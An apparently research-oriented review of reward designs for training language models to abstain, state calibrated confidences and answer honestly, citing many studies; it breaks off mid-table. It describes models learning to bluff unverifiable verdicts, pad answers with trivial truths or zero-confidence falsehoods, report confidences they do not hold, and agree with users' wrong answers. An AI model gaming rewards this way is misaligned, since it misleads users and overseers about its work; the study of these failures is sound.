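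The first version drew a threshold t between 0 and 1 at random for each problem, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The stated threshold had little effect on the model's behaviour. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and it still gave some wrong answers at t = 1. Its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose.

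Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. One problem in a hundred has a threshold above 99%, and therefore a penalty of more than 99, and the average penalty, t/(1 − t), over all thresholds is infinite. Until a model learns to use the threshold in the prompt, the safest policy is to refuse every problem.

In the second version, the model states its confidence with each answer, and a simple rule replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the confidence is below the user's threshold. The user can change the threshold without retraining the model. Averaging over thresholds gives RLCR's formula, which is one of the rewards tested. Another is a rescaled log score, which comes from giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

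The benefit was measured by dividing right answers by wrong answers, averaging over all thresholds, and comparing the result with the ratio at t = 0. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the small model's ratio by about 2.2 and GPT-5's by about 1.2. The measure compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show that the small model is more reliable than GPT-5. A model that makes more mistakes also has more to gain from abstaining.

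The skill carried over to some extent from mathematics to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was much lower. Wu and colleagues also tested PPO's prediction of the reward at the end of an answer as a confidence estimate, which doesn't require the model to state a number. It was a strong baseline.

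### A legal model that stopped answering

Abstention can also increase when the reward has no term for it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for sounding like a lawyer. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the model gave an answer or whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

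Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but a length limit may explain it. The limit was 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that point, and the prompt required the answer at the end. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many of them before the model reached its answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to answer, and suggest testing the model with a higher limit. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but the 66% comes from only about 35 answers.

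The experiment also shows a weakness in using TruthRL's three-level reward to measure progress. Sahoo and Shenk recorded the same 1, 0 and −1 score during training without using it as a reward, and it stayed close to zero. On the test questions, it would have been 0.10 before training (50% right, 40% wrong) and about 0.035 afterwards (7.2% right, 3.7% wrong). A developer watching only this score could easily have missed that the model had nearly stopped answering.

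### When a claim that nobody can check pays for certain

A model that abstains gets a known reward, while its reward for answering depends on whether the answer is right. It faces the same choice whenever training rewards a claim that the grader can't check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that judges whether a short program works. The model can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input for which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. It can also answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can prove.

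One of their programs should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression but subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1. For the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model that gives this input as a counterexample earns r. If it answers "correct", it earns b, as it would for that answer on any program. Bottman and Oblomkov call answering "correct" on a buggy program a bluff, and answering "buggy" with a counterexample an attempt.

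If p is the share of attempts that the checker accepts, an attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. Suppose k of the n responses in a GRPO group bluff and the rest are attempts. Without division by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov left out, the average advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Every group that contains both therefore pushes toward attempts if pr/b is above 1 and toward bluffs if it is below 1. For one of their code models, b = 0.3 and p = 0.735, so r has to be above 0.41 to favour attempts.

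Penalising wrong answers leads to the same comparison as paying for "I don't know". If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, adding λ to every reward gives 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The condition p(1 + λ)/λ > 1 then reduces to p > λ/(1 + λ), which is the threshold t. Bottman and Oblomkov trace this rule to a 1970 paper by C. Chow.

To test the condition, they trained small models with pr/b above and below 1, measuring p before reinforcement learning. They used programs, an abstention task, and logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In the puzzles, the reward function deliberately gives b for answering "derivable" without a proof, and gives r for "underivable" only if the model lists everything that does follow. Depth 2 and depth 3 refer to the number of steps in the proofs.

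Honesty is measured as the share of buggy programs the model calls "buggy", or of underivable statements it calls "underivable". For the abstention task, the measure is the share of problems the model answers. A run survives if this share ends at 60% or higher, and collapses if it ends at 20% or lower.

| Task and model | p before training | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
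|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Puzzles, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. The code results are less decisive, because runs at 1.25 first fell close to zero and had recovered only to between 39% and 49% when training ended. Many of the figures also rest on a single run.

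### The checker and the lottery

Some runs survived slightly below 1 because training raised the success rate. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r for "underivable" with probability p, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The two rewards have the same expected value at the start of training, but better attempts don't increase the expected reward from the lottery.

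On the depth-2 puzzles at pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. Under the lottery, the models made fewer attempts and their success rate did not improve.

Below the threshold, bluffs gradually replace attempts, and each lost attempt leaves the checker less to reward. A run recovers only if its success rate passes b/r before attempts have almost vanished. The paper's title refers to this race. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived and the other was undecided, at 35%.

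Before the runs on the depth-3 puzzles at 0.92 finished, the researchers recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of winning the race within 160 steps, and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker won, but they ended between 20% and 47%, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

### The early dip and the ceiling

The simple comparison considers only buggy programs, but half of the programs in training were correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and each update that reinforces it also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore replace the condition with

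p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on buggy programs, weighted toward those on which the model still gives both verdicts. For programs, κ is s × Wₒ/Wₜ, where Wₒ and Wₜ measure how undecided the model still is about correct and buggy programs respectively, and s measures how strongly an update on a correct program affects the verdict on a buggy one.

As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, Wₒ shrinks and κ falls. A run with a ratio slightly above 1 should therefore bluff more at first and recover later. Before training, 1 + κ corresponded to a pr/b of about 2.1 for both code models. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen called "buggy" fell from 66% to 1% within 20 steps, stayed near zero until step 60, and reached 39% by step 100.

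When Qwen was trained on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared, and after 10 steps the model labelled 92% of the buggy programs "buggy". But by step 30 it also labelled every correct program "buggy".

If r is large enough, the push toward answering "buggy" also carries over to correct programs and outweighs the reward for calling them "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would happen above a ratio of about 2.2. They trained each model once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3.

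| Model | pr/b | Buggy programs called "buggy" | Correct programs called "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Before training | 66% | 80% |
| | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Before training | 65% | 74% |
| | 0.95 | 3% | 100% |
| | 1.25 | 49% | 94% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who tested only on buggy programs would have judged these the best runs. The dip disappears at a ratio close to the one where the ceiling begins, so almost no setting avoids both problems on this task.

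When both verdicts can be proved, the designer can discourage bluffing by rewarding only valid proofs. On the logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 90% honest. In this setup, there is no such proof that a program is correct, so the designer has to give some reward for that verdict without checking it.

### Too high a penalty

The abstention runs used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the formula gives a critical penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The table shows how often the model answered held-out problems after 100 training steps.

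| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even probability | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.36 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model at first lost reward on average by answering, but within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the 75% needed to gain reward by answering. At a penalty of 9.36, it needed 90% but reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs before it stopped answering. By the end, it said "I don't know" even to problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

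This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal if developers use it for training. Their calculation treats each question separately, so a model should still answer the problems it always solves, but in these runs the model mostly learned one policy for all problems. A penalty of 9, which they list as a natural choice, is almost the same as the penalty that made this model stop answering. At the lower penalties, the model answered too often, including on most of the problems where its chance of success had been below the threshold.

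TruthRL suggests that models can learn to be more selective. Before training, Llama given documents was right on only 41% of the test questions it answered, below TruthRL's threshold of 50%. After training, it still answered 63% of the questions and was right on 70% of those. TruthRL also used larger models and different questions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Paying generously first

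If a model's success rate rises during training, the reward can start easy and become stricter. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training with the checker at a ratio above 1, then lowering the ratio once the success rate is high enough to keep it above 1.

They trained the depth-2 model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to a value that would have given a ratio of 0.95 at the original success rate of 0.77. The success rate had risen to 0.87 by then, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas models trained with the lower r from the start had fallen to as low as 6% honest before recovering. They repeated the experiment with the lottery in the first 100 steps. This time the success rate did not rise, and honesty dropped to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

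The depth-3 model gained more. A first phase that rewarded only valid proofs raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. In three later runs with the stricter reward, it stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended between 78% and 82%. The model trained on the stricter reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended no higher than 47%.

The equivalent schedule for abstention would start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it only after the model's accuracy passes the threshold for the larger penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this, but the GSM8K runs suggest that it could help. At the smallest penalty, accuracy on answered problems rose to 79%, which is enough for a penalty of about 3.8 but well short of the 90% that a penalty of 9 requires.

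## A confidence for each claim in a long answer

Rewards for abstention give a whole answer a single score, but a biography contains many claims. A model writing about a painter might have very high confidence in his nationality, fairly high confidence in his birth year and low confidence in who taught him. It can state a confidence for each claim, and the grader can score each confidence against whether it judged that claim correct. (Wu and colleagues' method at ByteDance can also flag individual claims.) The reward then has to combine these scores into one number, and how it combines them affects how many claims the model should make.

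### Averages, sums and the choice of claims

Let c be the stated confidence in a claim, and let z be 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if not. The Brier score gives each claim a penalty of (c − z)². If the list of claims is fixed, the average and the sum of these penalties are both proper, because each confidence affects only its own term, and that term's expected value is lowest when c equals the claim's true chance of support. But the model also chooses which claims to make, and a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that it chooses well.

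If a model reports its confidence honestly, a claim with probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and about 0.01 at 99%. A painter's biography with five claims at 60% therefore has an average expected penalty of 0.24. Adding fifteen trivial claims at 99% each, such as "he used paint", lowers the average to about 0.07 without telling the reader anything new about the painter.

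Adding a claim lowers the expected average penalty whenever the claim's own p(1 − p) is below the current average. If the average is 0.24, any claim with a confidence above 60% or below 40% lowers it. "He was born on the Moon, 0% sure" has no penalty, so it lowers the average slightly more than a trivial truth does. Cutting the five uncertain claims and keeping only trivial ones lowers the average further.

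Summing the penalties removes this reward for padding, because no claim can reduce the total. But the five claims at 60% now have a total penalty of 1.2, while an empty answer has a penalty of 0. Every claim that isn't completely certain increases the total, so the model does best by leaving the answer empty.

A designer could try to fix this by giving each claim a positive score, 1 − (c − z)². An honest claim then has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is never below 0.75, so any extra claim raises the expected total.

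A better option is to give each claim the RLCR reward, z − (c − z)², minus a fixed penalty k. The penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence c, so the expected reward is still highest when c equals p, the probability that the claim is supported. That reward is p² − k, so a claim is worth making if p is above √k, which is 50% when k = 0.25.

| Reward | Five claims at 60% | Fifteen trivial truths added at 99% | Fifteen obvious falsehoods added at 0% | No claims |
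|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Brier scores, negative | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.06 | Undefined |
| Sum of Brier scores, negative | −1.20 | −1.35 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Sum of 1 − Brier | 3.80 | 18.65 | 18.80 | 0 |
| Sum of RLCR − 0.25 | 0.55 | 11.50 | −3.20 | 0 |

Only the last reward ranks the original biography above both silence and the version with added falsehoods, but it still adds about 0.73 for each trivial truth. Changing the scoring rule won't solve this, because the rule only compares confidences with verdicts, and a trivial truth stated with near-certainty should score well. The reward needs a separate relevance check or a limit on how many claims it counts.

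### An F1 weighted by confidence

Another tempting idea is to let each claim count toward F1 in proportion to its stated confidence, so that a claim at 30% does less good if it is right and less harm if it is wrong. Below the cap on recall, the formula becomes

weighted F1 = 2 × Σcz / (Σc + K)

where Σ means a sum over all claims. This score is not proper. Take one claim with probability p. Let A be the expected value of Σcz for the other claims, and B their total confidence plus K. The expected score is 2(A + cp)/(B + c), which changes with c at the rate

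2(pB − A) / (B + c)²

The sign of this rate doesn't depend on c, so the model should state 100% confidence if p is above A/B and 0% if p is below it. A/B is half the expected score of the rest of the answer, so this is F1's usual break-even rule, except that the model states 100% or 0% confidence instead of making or omitting the claim.

Suppose the painter's biography has 20 claims, each with a 60% chance of support, and K is 20. Stating an honest 60% for every claim gives an expected score of 0.45, and stating 100% gives 0.60. The threshold is then 0.30, so the model should also state 100% for a further claim with only a 35% chance of support.

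It is safer to calculate F1 from the verdicts alone and score the confidences separately with a proper scoring rule. For any given list of claims, the model then maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest confidences, but F1 and the choice to average or sum the confidence scores still influence which claims it includes.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This approach avoids adding up claims. The definition depends on the reader as well as the model, since one person may take "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another 90%.

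Training starts with a question from an existing dataset that has a known answer. Another language model turns the question into a request for a paragraph, and the model being trained writes the paragraph. A stand-in for the user then reads it and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

Suppose the question is about the painter's birth year, and the model's evidence supports 1874 at 70%, 1871 at 20% and 1880 at 10%. If the paragraph conveys these probabilities and the reader adopts them, the average reward is −0.80. If the paragraph states 1874 without qualification, and the reader gives that year 98% and the others 1% each, the average is −1.40. If it leaves out the year and the reader considers all three equally likely, the reward is −1.10. Giving the probabilities therefore scores best, and omitting the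 year scores better than false certainty. Band and colleagues object to abstention for a similar reason, because it gives the user no plausible claims and no idea how likely they are.

Before reinforcement learning, the model has to learn to express doubt in a paragraph. Band and colleagues sample many answers to the same request and have a language model summarize them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. If one answer appears in 90% of the samples and another in 5%, the summary should reflect those percentages. They then train the model to write such summaries directly.

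They applied the method to Llama 2 7B. In tests with people and language models, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factuality, with comparable accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, none of which it was trained on.

The confidences stay in the text for the reader, and no step removes doubtful claims. The reward measures recall only for the fact the question asks for. If the question asks for the painter's birth year and the paragraph omits it, the reward falls, but omitting his teacher doesn't change the reward. Filler lowers the reward only if it misleads the reader, and the model can state any confidence in claims that don't affect the forecast without changing the reward.

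### A score after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, have the model write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A grader compares the sentence with evidence and rates its factual accuracy, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers divided by 10, let f be the rating and c the confidence. The score for one sentence is based on

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

and the reward averages these scores over the answer. If f is always 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log score. With ratings in between, the best confidence is the expected rating, so a confidence of 6 can mean a 60% chance that the whole sentence is right or near-certainty that the sentence is about 60% right. The best possible score is also lower for mixed sentences. A sentence that is certain to get a rating of 5 has a log penalty of at least 0.69, whereas a completely true or completely false sentence can have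 a penalty of almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues expect the model to give hallucinations low confidence so that the reader can spot them, and do not treat hallucinations as errors in themselves. Tan and colleagues observe that methods of this kind treat accuracy as secondary to calibration. The published code for LoVeC does add a small bonus for accuracy, and it also raises the score to the power of 1.5. A completely true sentence with a confidence of 10 scores 33.1 points, and a completely false one with a confidence of 0 scores 31.6. An honest sentence with an even chance of being completely right or completely wrong scores only 27.7 on average. Under this formula, an obvious falsehood labelled 0 scores higher than an honest attempt at any fact of which the model is less than about 95% sure.

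The main GRPO experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. The training questions came from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 people, things and topics mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. A frozen copy of the model was the grader during training, and GPT-4o graded the tests.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, but the better one has the grader's ratings as its confidences and the worse one has random numbers. These pairs can't teach the model to pad its answers, because they differ only in the confidences.

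In one test, the models rated their confidence in each sentence of fixed texts, so they couldn't improve their scores by choosing easier claims. The table shows the results for Llama. The correlation measures how closely the ranking of sentences by confidence matches their ranking by rated accuracy. LUQ is an earlier method that estimates confidence by sampling several answers and comparing them.

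| Method | WildHallucinations, Brier score | Calibration error | Correlation | Biographies, Brier score | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised training only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
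| DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

On the first set, the untrained model already had a low calibration error, but its confidences carried almost no information about which sentences were right. Training made them about as informative as LUQ, which takes roughly 20 times as long to run.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the log score with the squared difference, the GRPO model's calibration error on WildHallucinations rose from 0.025 to 0.087, and with the absolute difference it rose to 0.108. The absolute difference might have done even worse with right-or-wrong verdicts, because every target would have been 0 or 1, whereas graded ratings can fall in between.

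The models didn't visibly exploit the average. When they wrote their own text, the GRPO model's answers averaged 131 words, compared with 134 before training, and their accuracy rating rose from 0.72 to 0.73. An inspection of 100 answers from each trained version found no systematic repetition or copying. One likely reason is that training started from a model that wrote ordinary paragraphs, and GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes. A model that seldom writes an obvious falsehood with a confidence of 0 has little chance to learn that doing so raises its reward. But these checks don't measure recall or relevance, so they could miss a gradual shift toward safe, general statements.

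The reader sees every sentence with its score and has to ignore the doubtful ones, but a false claim can also get a high score. In an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence, the DPO model gave a confidence of 8 to the false claim that the ruling made a panel of scientific advisors responsible for evaluating experts. Three sentences later, it correctly described the trial judge as the gatekeeper, with a confidence of 10.

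### Dropping claims below 80%

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses confidences to decide which claims to include in an answer. Its method, CURE, has the model reason about a question, then list its claims with a confidence for each. A filter removes claims with confidence below 80%, and the model writes an answer from the rest, with the confidences still attached.

Reinforcement learning for accuracy uses a reward that ignores the confidences. If the list meets the requirements for format, relevance, verifiability and faithfulness to the reasoning, the reward is

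Σ(z − 0.6)

and otherwise it is −1. A supported claim earns 0.4 and an unsupported one loses 0.6, so the break-even probability is 60%. The painter's biography, with 12 of 20 claims supported, earns exactly 0. Fifteen trivial truths would raise that to 6, unless the relevance check rejects the answer. The check is the main protection against padding, and a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, carries it out. If the model knows little, the formula favors shorter lists. Twenty claims with a 50% chance each earn −2 on average, which is worse than the −1 for breaking the rules.

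The model learns its confidences in a separate stage, before the training for accuracy. Liu and Wang take lists the model has written, check the claims with VeriScore, and have a larger model correct the confidences without changing the claims. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected version. The accuracy training leaves out the tokens that express confidence, so that it doesn't disturb what the model has learned.

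They also tried a joint reward, which adds 1 − (c − z)² to each claim's score. They report that about 95% of the confidences ended up above 90%, whether or not the claims were right. They attribute this to right claims becoming much more common than wrong ones during training, and to GRPO comparing whole answers, whose rewards differ mainly because of what they claim. The sizes of the terms support the second explanation. At a confidence of 90%, a right claim earns 1.8 more than a wrong one, but stating 95% instead of an honest 84% lowers the expected reward by only 0.012.

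Another flaw in the joint reward, which Liu and Wang don't discuss, is that it always favors longer lists. With the same cost of 0.6, an honest claim earns p² + 0.4 on average. The added 1 exceeds the cost, so even an obvious falsehood given 0% confidence earns 0.4.

The evidence that separate training works better is mixed. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to cause hallucinations, CURE reached 84.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.667. The best joint version reached 83.9% and 0.621, but had a slightly better Brier score, 0.188 against 0.195. If the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same claims, both Brier scores are worse than the score of about 0.13 that a model would get by stating 84% confidence for every claim.

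The results on biographies are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on about 3,000 answers in the supervised stage and 4,000 questions in each later stage.

| Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Supervised training | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Training for format and relevance | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Calibration with DPO | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
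| Training for accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose by 15.5 points in the calibration stage, although the pairs in that stage contained the same claims. This is probably because the filter can remove more false claims once their confidences are lower. The final stage, which uses the reward above, added only 1.2 points.

The untrained model, whose confidences come from its token probabilities, was still better calibrated on biographies than the finished CURE model. Liu and Wang attribute this to the untrained model's low accuracy and uniformly low confidences. That could explain its low ECE but not its AUROC, which was slightly higher than CURE's.

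Liu and Wang report a score of 65.9% on biographies, against 47.1% for Meta's reward, a relative advantage of 39.9%. They took the 47.1% figure from Chen and colleagues' paper, where the untrained model scored 25.9%. The same untrained model scored 45.7% in Liu and Wang's paper. Each method therefore gained about 20 points over its own starting value, and the direct comparison of final scores means little.

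They measured recall with FactRBench, which has a reference list of claims for each question, and report that recall remained competitive with the untrained model's. Raising the filter's threshold increases accuracy but lowers recall, so users can choose the balance without retraining. In training, a penalty of 0.6 per claim gave the best combinations of accuracy and recall, but a penalty of 1.0 made the model too cautious. At 1.0, even a claim that is certain to be true adds nothing to the reward, so including a claim is never better than leaving it out.

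### Reliability labels in the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* presents Calibration-Aware Generation, a method that also drops doubtful material but has no reward of its own. It teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable, unreliable or not verifiable, and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. The labels stay in the reasoning, so the answer contains no confidences.

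The training data come from the model's own reasoning. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and the step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's original answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the VeriScore from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns from 5,000 questions processed this way. Smaller models then train further on 3,000 questions, writing their own answers and learning to match a larger model's probabilities for each token.

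The paper justifies the threshold with a break-even calculation like the one for abstention. The calculation treats each step as either right or wrong, but a step can contain several claims. If four of a step's five claims have support and the threshold is 80%, the whole step counts as reliable, and GPT-5 is instructed to treat it as fully correct.

The table shows averages over five sets of questions. The researchers also trained the models with Meta's reward and with the all-or-nothing reward for comparison. Llama served as a teacher, so it didn't go through the second stage.

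| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| Meta's reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| Meta's reward | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1% |
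| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, recall fell by less than three points even though the final answers became 63% shorter. Recall is capped at 100%, so it may not reflect all the supported claims that were lost. An answer that starts with three times the target number of supported claims can lose two thirds of them and still have a recall of 100%.

Most of the benefit seems to require both the filtered answers and the reliability labels. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen3-14B's F1 rose from 67.5% to 73.1% with both. It reached only 69.7% with filtering alone and 68.0% with labels alone. The labels also influence what the model writes. When the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

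No reward depends on the number of claims, so the method doesn't reward the model for adding trivial truths. It can still teach the model to leave out true claims about obscure subjects, because VeriScore tends to reject these claims and the model then learns from answers that omit them.

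## Whether a reward for truth makes a model honest

Nearly every reward so far depends on a judgment of whether a claim is true. Honesty depends on whether the claim matches what the model believes, so the two standards can disagree. The painter from the earlier example was born in 1874. A model might believe the year was 1874 or 1871, and in either case it might state its belief or something else.

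| Model's belief | Answer | Description | Binary correctness reward | Reward for stating the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | "1874" | Sincere and true | 1 | 1 |
| 1871 | "1871" | Sincere mistake | 0 | 1 |
| 1871 | "1874" | Lucky bluff | 1 | 0 |
| 1874 | "1871" | Insincere and false | 0 | 0 |

The truth reward measures honesty incorrectly in the two middle rows. Precision and F1 have the same problem, because they give full credit for a supported claim whether or not the model believed it. The reward in the last column has a different fault, since a model with false beliefs could earn it every time. That reward is also hypothetical, because no grader can look up a model's beliefs as it would a birth year.

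Over many questions, a reward for truth still often favors sincerity. Suppose a model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice 20% of the time. Stating the preferred answer earns an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the second choice, so training pushes the model toward saying what it believes.

A reward for truth stops favoring honesty when the model's first choice is less accurate than its alternatives. Suppose many websites repeat a myth about a group of painters. The model believes the myth, so on questions about it, the model's first choice is right 30% of the time and its second choice 50%. The reward therefore favors the second choice. Training might correct the belief, or it might only teach the model to give an answer it considers less likely. Both changes earn the same reward. If the grader's sources contain the myth and the model correctly believes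 it is false, the reward favors repeating the myth.

### Does calibration narrow the gap?

A proper scoring rule increases the penalty for bluffing. Suppose the model gives 1871 a 60% chance and 1874 a 20% chance, and these figures are accurate for questions of this kind. Under RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score from correctness, three possible answers earn the following rewards.

| Answer | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
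|---|---|---|---|
| "1871, 60% sure" | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| "1874, 20% sure" | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| "1874, 95% sure" | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.52 |

The confident bluff still gets the highest reward when it happens to be right, but its average reward is far lower than the sincere answer's. Stating doubt also reduces the penalty for a sincere mistake, from −1 at 100% confidence to −0.36. This is a good argument that calibration narrows the gap.

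The argument that a reward for truth makes a model honest depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answers to a certain kind of question, but only 60% of them are right. It earns 0.27 on average if it states the 90% it believes, and 0.36 if it states 60%. Unless training also lowers the model's internal confidence, the reward favors stating a number that the model doesn't believe.

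Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, distinguish factual calibration, which is agreement between confidence and accuracy, from faithful calibration, which is agreement between stated and internal confidence. They regard a trade-off between the two as inherent. If a model is internally 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, a user deciding whether to trust one would usually be better off being told 60%. But the model could learn to subtract 30 points on familiar kinds of question without becoming any more willing to report its own state.

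Such a correction might not carry over to new tasks, and RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar ones. But a sincere model can also misjudge its accuracy on unfamiliar questions, so calibration error alone isn't enough to tell whether a model is misreporting its confidence or is mistaken about its ability.

### Rewarding agreement with the user

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is a useful test because rewarding it can mean rewarding false answers. Sahoo reasoned that if sycophancy changes a model's beliefs, the change should appear in its probabilities. He trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. Agreeing with that answer earned a reward of 1, hedging earned 0.2 and contradicting it earned −1. Confident wording earned a bonus of up to 0.5.

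After 750 training steps, he tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option. For comparison, he trained another copy on correct answers to trivia questions.

| Model | Calibration error | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
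| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The experiment didn't find the calibration collapse named in the paper's title, as Sahoo more or less concedes in his discussion. He suspects the training was too weak. In a check before training, Qwen had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so the training had some resistance to overcome.

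Sahoo also applied a standard statistical correction to each model's probabilities, fitted on 200 of the questions. On the other 800, the sycophantic model's error after correction was 0.042. He stresses that this is higher than the 0.037 of the model trained on correct answers, but it is lower than the untrained model's 0.060, so it is weak evidence of lasting damage.

Such training could still make a model less honest, despite the null result. The model could learn to agree with a mistaken user while its probabilities for options A to D stay the same, and this test would not detect the change.

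### A bluffing model that still separates true from false

Some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to call almost every statement in the logic puzzles "derivable". Such a model might have lost the ability to recognize an underivable statement, or it might have kept the ability but stopped using it in its answers.

To find out, they used a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations using learned weights. A positive sum means "derivable" and a negative sum means "underivable". They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, kept it fixed, and applied it to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on puzzles with two-step proofs.

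The result has two parts, which a small invented example makes clearer:

| | Scores of two underivable statements | Scores of two derivable statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3, −2 | 2, 3 |
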